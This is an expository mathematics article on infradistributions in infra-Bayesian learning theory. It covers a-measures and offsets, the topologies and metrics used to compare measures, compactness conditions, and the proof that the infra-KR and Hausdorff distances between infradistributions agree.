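# Topologies, metrics and compactness on spaces of infradistributions

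## Infradistributions and why they need a notion of closeness

An infradistribution is a generalized probability distribution that represents a belief as a set of candidate distributions, each with two extra numbers attached. The value of a bet is the lowest expected payoff that any candidate gives. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the idea in 2020 as the basis of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe their surroundings exactly. Anyone trying to prove that such an agent learns soon needs to know when a sequence of these beliefs approaches a limit, how far apart two beliefs are, and which collections of beliefs are compact (a property, defined below, that guarantees limits and maxima). These are questions in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and continuity.

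The theory responds to a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent spreads probability over a list of hypotheses, and its strongest guarantees hold only if one of them is exactly true. Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa (Kosoy) argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that an agent cannot meet this condition when the world is more complex than its own computations. Such an agent may still learn a true property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0". This property leaves the remaining bits open, so no single distribution expresses it, but the set of all distributions that satisfy it does.

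Sets of probabilities were studied before the theory of infradistributions. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), who built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, relate the theory to the work of Walley and Levi on imprecise probability. They note that the theory differs by including an extra term called the offset.

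### A coin of uncertain bias

Suppose we know only that a coin's chance of heads, p, lies in [0.2, 0.5], and we have no probability distribution over the values in that interval. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

A bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails has expected payoff p, so its worst-case expectation is 0.2, reached at p = 0.2. The opposite bet has expected payoff 1 − p, so its worst-case expectation is 0.5, reached at p = 0.5. Both bets together pay 1 for certain, but their worst-case expectations add up to only 0.7 because the two minima occur at different values of p. Ordinary expectations are additive, but worst-case expectations are only concave, which means that the worst-case expectation of a mixture of two bets is at least the same mixture of their separate worst-case expectations. For example, half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain, while the average of the two worst-case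 expectations is 0.35.

If we keep only the two coins with p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the value of every bet stays the same, because an expected payoff is linear in p and so has its lowest point at an end. The values also stay the same if we keep only the coins strictly between 0.2 and 0.5, though no remaining coin attains the worst case. To avoid having several sets for one belief, the theory uses a set that is convex (it contains all mixtures of its members) and closed (it contains its limits). Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, work entirely with beliefs of this kind, defining an imprecise belief as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions and its expectation as the minimum expectation over the set. One of their examples is a robot that can describe its own movements by fixed distributions but the behaviour of the people around it only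 by sets.

### Mass and offset

After an observation, a set of distributions no longer holds enough information. The distributions assigned different probabilities to the observation, and normalizing each one separately would erase those differences, so each must keep a mass. Each distribution also has an expected payoff from the branches that the observation ruled out. A worst-case decision made after the observation agrees with the plan made beforehand only if the total still includes that payoff, so each distribution must also keep an offset.

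The resulting pair (λμ, b) is an a-measure, where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is the mass and b ≥ 0 is the offset. Its value for a payoff function f is λ times the expectation of f under μ, plus b.

Diffractor and Vanessa show why the offset matters with a small game. A player sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". Under one set of rules, COPY, the player earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. Under the other, REVERSE HEADS, the player earns 0.5 after tails whatever they say, while after heads they earn 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The player has no probabilities for which rules apply. Saying "tails" after tails is never worse, so the player only has to decide what to say after heads. Planning to say "tails" there has an expected reward of 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, while planning to say "heads" has 1 and 0.25.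 The worst cases are 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", so a player who wants the best worst case should plan to say "tails".

Then the coin lands heads. If the player forgets the tails branch, the two answers tie, because each earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other. With a-measures, both candidates keep mass 0.5, and the reward from the tails branch goes into the offset, which is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. "Heads" then scores 1 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases, 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", are the same as in the original plan.

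Aryal and colleagues write the general step as

(λμ, b) ↦ (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)),

where L equals 1 on outcomes compatible with the observation and 0 elsewhere, and g is the payoff function. The first entry cuts the measure down to what remains possible. The second adds the expected payoff of everything else.

### From sets of a-measures to infradistributions

An infradistribution is a set H of pairs (m, b), subject to conditions that leave only one set for each belief. Its expectation functional h gives every payoff function f the value

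h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H },

where m(f) is the integral of f against m, and the infimum, or greatest lower bound, equals the minimum whenever some pair attains it.

As with the coin, closing the set and filling in mixtures changes no value. Adding a pair that never scores below the ones already present also changes no value. Upper completion adds all such pairs, and which ones qualify depends on the payoffs the theory allows. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, some of the added pairs may include negative measure. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may have a negative part, provided b is at least the total size of that part. For example, m might put 0.6 on heads and −0.1 on tails, with b = 0.1. The lowest value of this pair is 0, on the bet that pays 1 on tails and 0 on heads. An sa-measure never scores below 0, so adding one to a pair in H never lowers that pair's score. If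 payoffs may be any bounded function, including negative ones, only the pairs (0, b) with b ≥ 0 have this property, and upper completion only raises offsets.

A minimal point is a point of H that upper completion could not have added. For the coin, the minimal points are the distributions with p from 0.2 to 0.5, each with offset 0. The coin with p = 0.3 and offset 0.7 also belongs to H, but it is not minimal, since H contains the same coin with offset 0. The pair that puts 0.4 on heads and 0.7 on tails, with offset 0, is the coin with p = 0.3 plus a surplus of 0.1 on heads. When payoffs lie in [0, 1], the surplus cannot lower the score, so the pair belongs to H but is not minimal. When payoffs may be negative, the pair is not in H, because a certain loss of 1 scores −1.1 at this pair and −1 at every original coin.

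The minimal points alone determine h, so the agent that Aryal and colleagues built stores only those that are not mixtures of others. For the coin, these are the two points at p = 0.2 and p = 0.5.

Normalization requires h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for constant payoffs. An inframeasure is the same kind of object without this requirement. Normalizing an inframeasure means subtracting h(0) from every offset and then dividing masses and offsets by h(1) − h(0). In the game above, after the coin has landed heads, h(0) is 0.25 and h(1) is 0.75. After normalization, COPY and REVERSE HEADS both have mass 1, and their offsets are 0.5 and 0 respectively. The division fails when h(1) = h(0), much as Bayesian conditioning fails on an event of probability zero.

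An infradistribution is crisp if all its minimal points are probability distributions with offset 0. The coin example and the imprecise beliefs of Appel and Kosoy are crisp. The updated belief in the game is not crisp, because COPY still has an offset of 0.5.

The set H and the functional h describe the same object. Every infradistribution has exactly one functional, and every functional that is concave, monotone (a better payoff never has a lower value), normalized and suitably continuous determines exactly one set. Appel's first proof of this second claim for non-compact spaces failed and had to be repaired. In the coin example, the values of two bets are enough to recover the set. The bet on heads is worth 0.2, which rules out every p below 0.2, and the bet on tails is worth 0.5, which rules out every p above 0.5, leaving the interval from 0.2 to 0.5. Closeness can therefore mean that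 two sets nearly coincide, or that two functionals give nearly equal expectations.

### The vocabulary of closeness

A metric assigns a distance to each pair of points. The distance is zero exactly when the points coincide, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point never shortens it. For coins with biases p and q, |p − q| is a metric.

A set is open if, for each of its points, it also contains every point within some small distance. The biases strictly between 0.2 and 0.5 form an open set, but the set is no longer open if it includes the endpoints. A topology is the collection of all open sets, and mathematicians can specify one without a metric, as long as it obeys a few rules about unions and intersections. A sequence converges to a point if every open set around the point contains all but finitely many terms of the sequence. For instance, coins with bias 0.5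 − 1/n converge to the fair coin as n grows.

A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The rational numbers are not complete, because the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, ... converges to √2, which is not rational.

A set is compact if every family of open sets that covers it has a finite subfamily that also covers it. In a metric space, this is equivalent to every sequence in the set having a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The set of biases from 0 to 1 is compact, but the set of natural numbers is not, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence.

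A Polish space has a topology that comes from some complete metric, and it has a countable dense subset, meaning a list of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The real line is an example, with the rational numbers as the list.

### What the theory needs from a topology

The agent of Aryal and colleagues handles decisions with finitely many outcomes and can find the worst case by searching a finite list of vertices. An agent whose history never ends faces infinitely many possible histories, and usually infinitely many hypotheses and policies, so the choice of topology matters.

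One requirement is that limits of infradistributions are themselves infradistributions. If a learner's belief about a coin narrows through the intervals [0.2, 0.5 + 1/n], it should approach [0.2, 0.5], and that limit should be a legitimate belief. For general infradistributions, this has to be proved. The Lipschitz constant of a functional is the largest ratio of the change in expectation to the change in the payoff function, where the change in the payoff function is measured by its largest change at any point. Functionals with finite Lipschitz constants can converge to one without a finite constant, so a definition that requires a finite constant would exclude that limit.

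A prior over hypotheses raises a different difficulty, because each hypothesis is itself an infradistribution. For a countable list of hypotheses, weights that add up to 1 are enough. But for an uncountable family, such as the intervals [a, a + 0.3] for all a between 0 and 0.7, one must first decide which sets of hypotheses have a probability. The usual choice is the sets generated from the open sets, which requires a topology on infradistributions.

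Beliefs also have to vary continuously with policy, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after each history. Diffractor and Vanessa's fundamental object is the belief function, which maps each policy to beliefs about what happens under that policy. Two policies that first differ at the thousandth step produce the same early history, so the beliefs attached to them should be close. If beliefs could jump between nearby policies, knowing the value of one policy would not help estimate the values of those near it.

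Finally, the agent needs a policy with the best worst case, but one may not exist. For example, among all coins whose probability of heads is strictly below 1, none has the greatest probability of heads. A continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum and minimum, so a best policy exists if the policies form a compact set and the worst-case value varies continuously over it.

Each of these needs is easy to meet alone. If every two different beliefs are at distance 1, every function from beliefs to numbers is continuous, but [0.2, 0.5 + 1/n] never gets closer to [0.2, 0.5], and only finite collections are compact. If the only open sets are the empty set and the whole space, every collection is compact, but every sequence converges to every belief. Adding open sets makes it easier for functions of a belief to be continuous but harder for beliefs to converge, so the topology has to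 balance the two.

### Three versions of the definition

Appel published three versions of the definition, and the changes between them affect nearly every theorem about closeness. The first two appeared on 27 August and 16 December 2020, according to *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index page on the forum LessWrong. The third followed in April 2022 and replaced the topological part of the second.

| Version | Underlying space | Payoff functions | Lipschitz condition | Compactness condition |
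|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Compact metric space | Continuous, values in [0, 1] | Uniform continuity; a finite constant only for "bounded" infradistributions | None in general; for the bounded kind, minimal points lie in a compact set |
| December 2020 | Polish space | All bounded continuous functions | A finite constant of any size | Compact almost-support, with one compact set for each tolerance |
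| April 2022 | Polish space | All bounded continuous functions, or values in [0, 1] | A constant of at most 1 | Continuity in the strict topology; for all bounded functions, this amounts to compact almost-support with one compact set for each tolerance and each bound on the functions |

Uniform continuity means that a small enough change in the payoff function has a small effect on the expectation, with the same threshold for all functions. This is weaker than having a finite Lipschitz constant. A compact almost-support is a compact set such that changing a function outside it barely alters the function's expectation. An ordinary probability distribution on the natural numbers always has one, since for any tolerance some finite set {1, …, N} contains all but that much of the probability. Under the strict topology, a sequence of functions converges if the functions share a bound and converge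 uniformly on each compact set.

Strictly speaking, the April 2022 definition describes inframeasures. It requires h(0) ≥ 0 instead of normalization, and it allows one extra object whose expectation is infinite for every function.

The requirements in the Lipschitz column affect which beliefs count as infradistributions. For example, a belief about a coin might contain two candidates, both with offset 0. One is the fair coin, and the other puts mass 2 on heads and none on tails. The expectation of a bet f is the smaller of ½f(heads) + ½f(tails) and 2f(heads), which satisfies normalization. A bet that pays 1 on tails and 0 on heads has expectation 0. Raising the payoff on heads to 0.1 raises the expectation to 0.2, which is twice the change in the payoff. This belief is an infradistribution under both 2020 versions but not under the 2022 version, so a theorem proved for the 2022 version does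 not cover it.

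## Convergence of measures and signed measures

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, so to compare two infradistributions we first need a way to compare a-measures. Their offsets are numbers and converge in the usual sense, but their measures can converge in several senses. The sense we choose determines which sets of a-measures are closed and which are compact.

### Three ways to compare measures

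All three notions below compare measures m and m′ through the integrals m(f) and m′(f) of test functions f.

Total variation distance is the largest difference |m(f) − m′(f)| over all measurable functions f, continuous or not, with values between −1 and 1. It equals the total mass of the positive part of m − m′ plus the total mass of the negative part.

In the weak topology, a sequence mₙ converges to m if mₙ(f) converges to m(f) for every bounded continuous function f. Convergence may be much slower for some functions than for others. Bogachev's *Weak Convergence of Measures* is a textbook on the subject.

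The Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance between two signed measures is again the largest difference between their integrals of the same function, but over a smaller class of functions, those that are bounded by 1 and 1-Lipschitz. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than the distance from x to y. The KR size of a signed measure is its KR distance from the zero measure.

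The names vary between authors. The article *Convergence of measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses "weak" for a stricter notion, convergence under every bounded linear functional. *Homogenisation of dynamical optimal transport on periodic graphs* (2021) uses "weak*" for the topology called weak here.

Let δₓ be a mass of 1 at the point x, and consider the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. They converge weakly to δ₁, because the integral of a continuous function f against the nth point mass is f(1 − 10⁻ⁿ), which tends to f(1). The KR distance from the nth point mass to δ₁ is exactly 10⁻ⁿ, because a 1-Lipschitz function can change by at most that much between the two points, and f(x) = x changes by exactly that much. The sequence does not converge to δ₁ in total variation, because each point mass is at distance 2 from δ₁, the greatest possible distance between two probability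 distributions. The function that is 1 at the point 1 and −1 everywhere else attains this distance.

The same thing happens with environments that differ only after a very late time. Suppose a fair coin produces every observation in one environment. In another, the coin produces the observations at steps 0 to 999, and every later observation is heads. The event that all observations from step 1000 on are heads has probability 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so the total variation distance is again 2. To define a KR distance, let two infinite histories that first differ at step t lie γᵗ apart, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Draw the first thousand observations once and continue them as each environment would. The two resulting histories are at most γ¹⁰⁰⁰ apart, so the expectation of any 1-Lipschitz function differs by at most γ¹⁰⁰⁰ between the environments. For γ = 0.99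 this is less than 0.00005.

### Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Appel chose the weak topology in August 2020 with such environments in mind. An agent may have no hypothesis that matches the world forever but still have one that is accurate for the next thousand steps, another for the next million, and so on. These hypotheses converge weakly to the truth, but they may all stay at distance 2 from it in total variation, so convergence in that sense would require what Appel calls a "perfect match" in the hypothesis space.

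Appel compares this to time discounting, and the comparison is exact under the metric above. Suppose the reward at step t lies between 0 and 1, depends only on the history up to that step, and has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. Two histories that first differ at step T then differ in total reward by at most γᵀ, which is also the distance between them. Total discounted reward is therefore a 1-Lipschitz function of the history, so its expected values in two environments differ by at most the KR distance between those environments.

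The weak topology suits agents that discount future reward, but the argument fails for an agent that values its long-run average reward. That average depends only on the distant future, so two environments can be arbitrarily close in KR distance even though one has average reward 0 and the other 1.

Appel also had a technical reason for using the weak topology. Under it, the continuous linear functionals on signed measures are exactly those given by integrating a continuous function, and the correspondence between sets of measures and expectation functionals relies on this fact.

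### Where KR distance agrees with the weak topology

For non-negative measures, KR distance and the weak topology give the same convergent sequences. On a compact space X the proof is short.

Suppose the KR distance from mₙ to m tends to 0, and let f be continuous. For any ε > 0, some Lipschitz function g stays within ε of f everywhere. Pachl (2010), in *Weak uniform structures on probability distributions*, gives a formula for one: g(y) is the supremum over x of f(x) − ε − k·d(x, y), for a large enough k. Write |m| for the total size of m, and let C be the larger of g's Lipschitz constant and its largest absolute value. Then

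|mₙ(f) − m(f)| ≤ C · KR(mₙ, m) + ε(|mₙ| + |m|).

The first term tends to 0. The second is small if the sizes |mₙ| have a common bound. For non-negative measures they do, because the size of such a measure is mₙ(1), which converges since the constant function 1 is one of the KR test functions.

For the other direction, suppose mₙ converges weakly to m. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the KR test functions on a compact space form a compact set, so every test function is within ε of one of finitely many. Once the integrals of those finitely many functions are within ε of their limits, the integral of every test function is within ε(1 + |mₙ| + |m|) of its limit. The KR distance therefore tends to 0.

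In *Kantorovich type topologies on spaces of measures and convergence of barycenters*, Afonin and Bogachev (2022) prove the agreement for non-negative measures on much more general spaces. For signed measures, they prove it within tight sets of bounded total size (tightness is explained below) and, on separable spaces, within weakly compact sets.

### A signed sequence with vanishing KR size

A signed measure can have large positive and negative parts that nearly cancel. The integral of the constant function 1 against it is then small even though its total size is large, so the first half of the proof fails.

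On the interval [0, 1], let

mₙ = n(δ at 1/n² − δ at 0).

For n = 10, mₙ has mass 10 at 0.01 and mass −10 at 0. The integral of a 1-Lipschitz function f against mₙ is n(f(1/n²) − f(0)), which is at most n · 1/n² = 1/n. The KR size of mₙ is therefore at most 1/n, so the sequence converges to the zero measure in KR distance.

The function √x is continuous on [0, 1], and its integral against mₙ is n(1/n − 0) = 1 for every n. Its integral against the zero measure is 0, so mₙ does not converge weakly to zero. It has no other weak limit either, because the integral of every Lipschitz function against mₙ tends to 0, and these integrals determine a measure.

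√x is not Lipschitz, because its graph is infinitely steep at 0, so the inequality above has to use a Lipschitz approximation g. The total size of mₙ is 2n, so an approximation error of ε can change the integral by as much as 2nε. For any fixed ε > 0, this bound becomes too large to be useful as n increases.

*A Wasserstein norm for signed measures* (2019) corrects the same mistake in an earlier paper, which had claimed that this kind of norm gives weak convergence for signed measures. It notes that the norms of a sequence can tend to 0 even though its nth term has total size 2n.

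No metric gives the weak topology on all signed measures over an infinite compact space. Take any k continuous functions and any k + 1 points. Afonin and Bogachev use the fact that some non-zero combination of point masses at these points gives all k functions the integral 0, since there are more unknown masses than equations. Scaling that combination up leaves the integrals at 0. Every weakly open set around the zero measure restricts only finitely many integrals, so it contains arbitrarily large signed measures. If the topology came from a metric, we could pick for each n a signed measure of total size at least n within distance 1/n of zero, and this sequence would converge weakly to zero. But the uniform boundedness principle, a standard theorem about Banach spaces, implies that the members of a weakly convergent sequence have a common bound on their total size. *Vague and basic convergence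 of signed measures* (2024) proves a similar result on the real line for vague convergence, which uses only continuous functions that vanish outside a bounded set.

A bound on total size removes the problem for sequences. In *On a Schur-like property for spaces of measures and its consequences*, Hille, Szarek and colleagues (2017) consider sequences of signed measures on a Polish space whose total sizes have a common bound. They prove that if the integral of every bounded Lipschitz function converges along such a sequence, the sequence converges in KR distance to some measure. They also show that the bound is necessary, using the signed measures on [0, 1] with density n·sin(2πnx) as a counterexample. The integral of each fixed Lipschitz function tends to 0, but for every n a zigzag function with slopes of ±1, matched to the sine wave, has integral 1/π².

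### What Appel changed

Appel's August 2020 post originally defined closeness between signed measures by KR distance. An edit replaced that definition with weak convergence.

The problem was also a minor reason for the move from sa-measures to a-measures in December 2020. One advantage Appel listed was that KR distance gives the weak topology on measures but not on signed measures. But Appel gave far more weight to the better behaviour of operations that build new infradistributions from old ones.

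Some of the August proofs still use the old distance. One of them shows that the upper completion of a closed set is closed. It splits each term of a convergent sequence into a point of the original set and an added sa-measure, finds limits for both parts, and uses a distance to show that these limits sum to the limit of the sequence. That step is easy to repair because addition is continuous in the weak topology and limits are unique.

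### The cone of sa-measures is closed

In the August version, upper completion adds sa-measures to a set that must stay closed, so the sa-measures should form a closed set. Appel proves that the limit of a weakly convergent sequence of sa-measures is an sa-measure. In a non-metrizable topology, however, a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences without being closed. The facts used in Appel's proof also imply that the set of sa-measures is closed.

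Recall that (m, b) is an sa-measure if b is at least the size of the negative part of m. This is equivalent to

m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every continuous f with values in [0, 1].

One direction is immediate because, if f lies between 0 and 1, m(f) can fall below zero by at most the size of the negative part of m, and b is large enough to offset this.

For the other direction, let s be the total mass of the negative part of m. The positive and negative parts of m are concentrated on disjoint sets. Given ε > 0, choose a compact set K inside the set that carries the negative part, so that K holds all but ε of the negative part's mass. Then choose an open set U containing K on which the positive part has mass less than ε. Some continuous function f with values in [0, 1] equals 1 on K and 0 outside U, so m(f) ≤ ε − (s − ε) = 2ε − s. Since m(f) + b ≥ 0, the offset b satisfies b ≥ s − 2ε. This holds for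 every ε > 0, so b ≥ s.

The set of sa-measures is closed in the weak topology. For each f, the pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ 0 form a closed half-space, because m(f) + b is continuous in (m, b), and the set of sa-measures is the intersection of these half-spaces. The same argument shows that the set of a-measures is closed, using the half-spaces m(f) ≥ 0 for continuous f ≥ 0 and the half-space b ≥ 0.

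By the Krein–Šmulian theorem, a convex set of signed measures on a compact metric space is weakly closed if it contains the limits of its weakly convergent sequences. Infradistributions are convex, so Appel's method of checking closedness with sequences is valid for them.

### Compact sets of measures

By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, the signed measures of total size at most M on a compact space X form a weakly compact set. When X is also a metric space, we can construct a convergent subsequence of any sequence of these measures directly. We choose a list f₁, f₂, … of continuous functions that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function. The integrals of f₁ lie in a bounded interval, so they converge along some subsequence. Within that subsequence we choose another along which the integrals of f₂ converge, and continue in the same way. The diagonal sequence, which takes the nth term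 of the nth subsequence, converges on every function in the list and hence on every continuous function.

A closed set of a-measures on a compact space is therefore compact exactly when its masses and offsets are bounded. The bounds are necessary because mass and offset are continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set is bounded. For sa-measures, Appel bounds the offset and the size of the positive part. The negative part needs no separate bound because it is never larger than the offset.

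On a non-compact space, mass can escape to infinity. For example, the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … on the natural numbers all have mass 1, but no subsequence converges. If f is 1 at every second point of any given subsequence and 0 elsewhere, the integrals of f along that subsequence alternate between 0 and 1.

Tightness prevents this. A set of measures is tight if for every ε > 0 there is a compact set K such that every measure in the set has mass less than ε outside K. For example, the probability distributions on {0, 1, 2, …} with mean at most 5 form a tight set. By Markov's inequality, each assigns probability at most 5/N to the numbers N and above, so the finite set {0, …, N − 1} serves as K for all of them whenever N > 5/ε.

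Hille and colleagues state Prokhorov's theorem for complete separable metric spaces, where a set of probability distributions has compact closure exactly when it is tight. They note that completeness is essential. For non-negative measures of varying mass, the condition is tightness and a bound on the masses. Afonin and Bogachev show that these two conditions also suffice for signed measures, if tightness refers to the positive and negative parts together. A later section gives the version for infradistributions, where each element of the set is itself a set of a-measures.

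### Bounded minimal points

An infradistribution is never compact as a set of pairs, because upper completion adds arbitrarily large offsets, but its minimal points may lie in a compact set. In the August 2020 setting, X is compact, payoffs lie in [0, 1] and all minimal points are a-measures. Appel proved that in this setting the minimal points lie in a compact set exactly when their masses are bounded, without a separate bound on the offsets.

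Half of this is clear already, since mass is bounded on any compact set. The other half needs a bound on the offsets, and a slightly sharpened form of Appel's argument provides one. Take two minimal points (λμ, b) and (λ′μ′, b′), and suppose that b′ > b + λ. Write

(λ′μ′, b′) = (λμ, b) + (λ′μ′ − λμ, b′ − b).

Suppose (λμ, b) and (λ′μ′, b′) are minimal points with b′ > b + λ. The negative part of λ′μ′ − λμ has size at most λ, which is less than b′ − b, so (λ′μ′ − λμ, b′ − b) is a non-zero sa-measure. Adding it to (λμ, b) gives (λ′μ′, b′), which contradicts the minimality of (λ′μ′, b′). Hence b′ ≤ b + λ, so any one minimal point gives an upper bound on the offsets of all the others.

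When payoffs are at most 1, the value of (λμ, b) is at most λ + b. A pair with an offset above λ + b always has a higher value, so it is never the worst case. Under the normalization h(1) = 1, some minimal points have λ + b arbitrarily close to 1, so no minimal point has an offset above 1.

Masses can still be unbounded, even with a single possible outcome. A payoff is then a number t between 0 and 1, and h(t) = √t meets every condition of the August definition. Its minimal points are the pairs with mass λ and offset 1/(4λ), for all λ ≥ ½. No compact set contains them all. For t = 0 the infimum of the offsets is 0, but no pair attains it. The functional h also has no finite Lipschitz constant, since √t is infinitely steep at 0.

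The result depends on payoffs being at most 1, and it fails for the later definitions that admit every bounded payoff function. Suppose the candidates for a coin are all probabilities of heads p with 0 < p ≤ 1, and the candidate p has offset 1/p − 1. This is an infradistribution, normalized and with Lipschitz constant 1. For payoffs in [0, 1], the worst case is always p = 1, so the belief is equivalent to certainty of heads. But a bet that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails has value 100p + 1/p − 1 at the candidate p. The lowest value is 19, at p = 0.1, where the offset is 9. Larger bets make smaller values of p the worst case, so every candidate is minimal. The candidates all have mass 1, but their offsets are unbounded, so no compact set contains them.

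## Distance between two infradistributions

We can measure how far apart two infradistributions are by comparing the positions of their sets, or by finding the payoff function on which their expectations differ most. In December 2020 Appel chose one distance of each kind and proved that they agree up to a factor of 2. A small change to the argument removes that factor. In 2022 Appel replaced the distance based on expectations, because some sequences of infradistributions fail to converge under the old one even though every expectation converges.

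### Three distances

The simplest distance compares the difference in expectation with the size of the payoff function:

sup over f ≠ 0 of |h(f) − h′(f)| / ‖f‖,

where ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f. For two probability distributions, this supremum distance is the total variation distance, so it too keeps different point masses at distance 2, however close together they are.

The Hausdorff distance uses the distance KR(m, m′) + |b − b′| between a-measures (m, b) and (m′, b′), where b and b′ are the offsets. The Hausdorff distance between H and H′ is the smallest r such that every point of each set is at distance at most r from the other set. The distance is finite even though both sets contain arbitrarily large offsets. By normalization, H′ contains some (m′, 0), and by upper completion it also contains (m′, b) for every b ≥ 0. A point (m, b) of H is therefore at most KR(m, m′) from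 H′, however large b is.

Appel's infra-KR distance of December 2020 is

sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖),

where f ranges over the bounded Lipschitz functions and Li(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f. Let s stand for the divisor. Then f/s is 1-Lipschitz and bounded by 1, which makes it one of the test functions in the definition of KR distance. Ordinary expectations scale with the payoff, so for two probability distributions the ratio for f is just the difference in expectation for f/s, and the infra-KR distance reduces to the KR distance.

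Worst-case expectations with offsets do not scale in this way, so the supremum has to include large functions. In the earlier coin example, the candidates are all probabilities of heads p with 0 < p ≤ 1, each with offset 1/p − 1. If heads and tails lie at distance 1, the payoffs of a KR test function for heads and tails differ by at most 1, so this belief has the same expectations on KR test functions as certainty of heads. The two beliefs differ on large bets, but a supremum over test functions alone would put them at distance 0.

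The infra-KR distance between them is 1. For a bet that pays t/2 on heads and −t/2 on tails, with t ≥ 1, the worst case is p = 1/√t, and the two expectations differ by (√t − 1)². The divisor is t, so the ratio is (1 − 1/√t)², which approaches 1 as t grows. Other bets with the same gap t between the payoffs have the same difference in expectation and a divisor at least as large.

### Why distance 0 means equality

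Appel's Proposition 41 states that the infra-KR distance is a metric. The distance is symmetric, and the triangle inequality holds for each f and hence for the supremum. The remaining claim is that two infradistributions at distance 0 are equal.

At distance 0, h and h′ agree on every bounded Lipschitz function. Appel extends this agreement first to uniformly continuous functions and then to all bounded continuous functions. We can do both steps at once. For a bounded continuous f, let

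fₙ(x) = inf over y of f(y) + n·d(x, y).

The function fₙ is n-Lipschitz, lies between −‖f‖ and f, and increases to f at every point. By Dini's theorem, the convergence is uniform on each compact set.

Compact almost-support provides, for any ε > 0, a compact set C with the following property: if two functions agree on C, their expectations differ by at most ε times the largest difference between the functions. Let δₙ be the largest gap between f and fₙ on C, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of h. The function min(f, fₙ + δₙ) agrees with f on C and stays within δₙ of fₙ everywhere, so

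|h(f) − h(fₙ)| ≤ 2ε‖f‖ + Lδₙ.

Since δₙ tends to 0 and ε can be as small as we like, h(fₙ) converges to h(f). The same holds for h′, and h(fₙ) = h′(fₙ) for every n, so h(f) = h′(f).

### From close sets to close expectations

Appel's Proposition 42 relates the two sides:

Hausdorff distance ≤ infra-KR distance ≤ 2 × Hausdorff distance.

The proof treats each a-measure (m, b) as an affine functional ψ(f) = m(f) + b. The pair belongs to H exactly when ψ(f) ≥ h(f) for every f. Geometrically, the points of H correspond to the hyperplanes that lie on or above the graph of h.

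The distance between two a-measures equals the largest difference between their affine functionals on KR test functions. This is because −f is a test function whenever f is. For at least one of f and −f, the difference in integrals has the same sign as the difference in offsets, so the absolute values of the two differences add.

Suppose the Hausdorff distance is less than r, and let f be a test function. For any ε > 0, H contains a point whose functional ψ satisfies ψ(f) ≤ h(f) + ε. Some point of H′, with functional ψ′, lies within r of it. Then

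h′(f) ≤ ψ′(f) ≤ ψ(f) + r ≤ h(f) + r + ε.

The argument also works with h and h′ exchanged, so the two expectations of f differ by at most r.

For a larger function f with divisor s, Appel uses the identity

ψ′(f) = s·ψ′(f/s) − (s − 1)·ψ′(0).

Both f/s and the zero function are test functions. At worst, ψ′ is r above ψ at f/s and r below it at 0, which gives a total error of sr + (s − 1)r. This is less than 2sr, and dividing by s leaves 2r. The factor of 2 comes from treating these two errors as if they were independent.

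The problem does not arise if h(af) = a·h(f) and h′(af) = a·h′(f) for all a ≥ 0, as is true for crisp infradistributions. The difference between h and h′ at f is then s times their difference at f/s, which is at most r, so the factor is 1.

The factor is in fact 1 for all infradistributions. Splitting the error into a part from the measures and a part from the offsets gives

ψ′(f) − ψ(f) = s·(m′(f/s) − m(f/s)) + (b′ − b) ≤ s·KR(m, m′) + |b′ − b| ≤ sr.

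The last step holds because s ≥ 1 and KR(m, m′) + |b′ − b| ≤ r. The infra-KR distance is therefore at most the Hausdorff distance. Appel's other inequality gives the reverse bound, so the two distances are equal.

### From close expectations to close sets

The other inequality is harder because we have to find a point of H′ knowing only how much the expectations differ. Let D be the infra-KR distance, and let ψ be the functional of some point of H. We need an affine functional ψ′ that satisfies ψ′ ≥ h′ and is within D of ψ on all test functions.

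Appel obtains ψ′ from the Hahn–Banach theorem. If two non-empty convex sets are disjoint and one of them is open, the theorem provides a hyperplane between them. Here the sets consist of pairs (f, y) of a function and a number:

- B contains the pairs in which f is a test function and y ≥ ψ(f) + D.
- A contains the mixtures of a pair (k, y₁) with y₁ < h′(k) and a pair (g, y₂) in which g is a test function and y₂ < ψ(g) − D. The first pair must have non-zero weight.

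Both sets are convex, and A is open because h′ is continuous. A hyperplane with A below it and B above it cannot be vertical, because A contains pairs over every function. It is therefore the graph of the functional ψ′ we need, which lies on or above h′ and stays between ψ − D and ψ + D on test functions. On a non-compact space, compact almost-support ensures that the linear part of ψ′ is integration against an ordinary measure.

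We still have to show that A and B are disjoint. Suppose they share a pair (f, y), with f = pg + (1 − p)k and p < 1. Membership in B gives a lower bound on y and membership in A gives an upper bound. Combining these with ψ ≥ h yields

(1 − p)(h′(k) − h(k)) > (1 + p)D.

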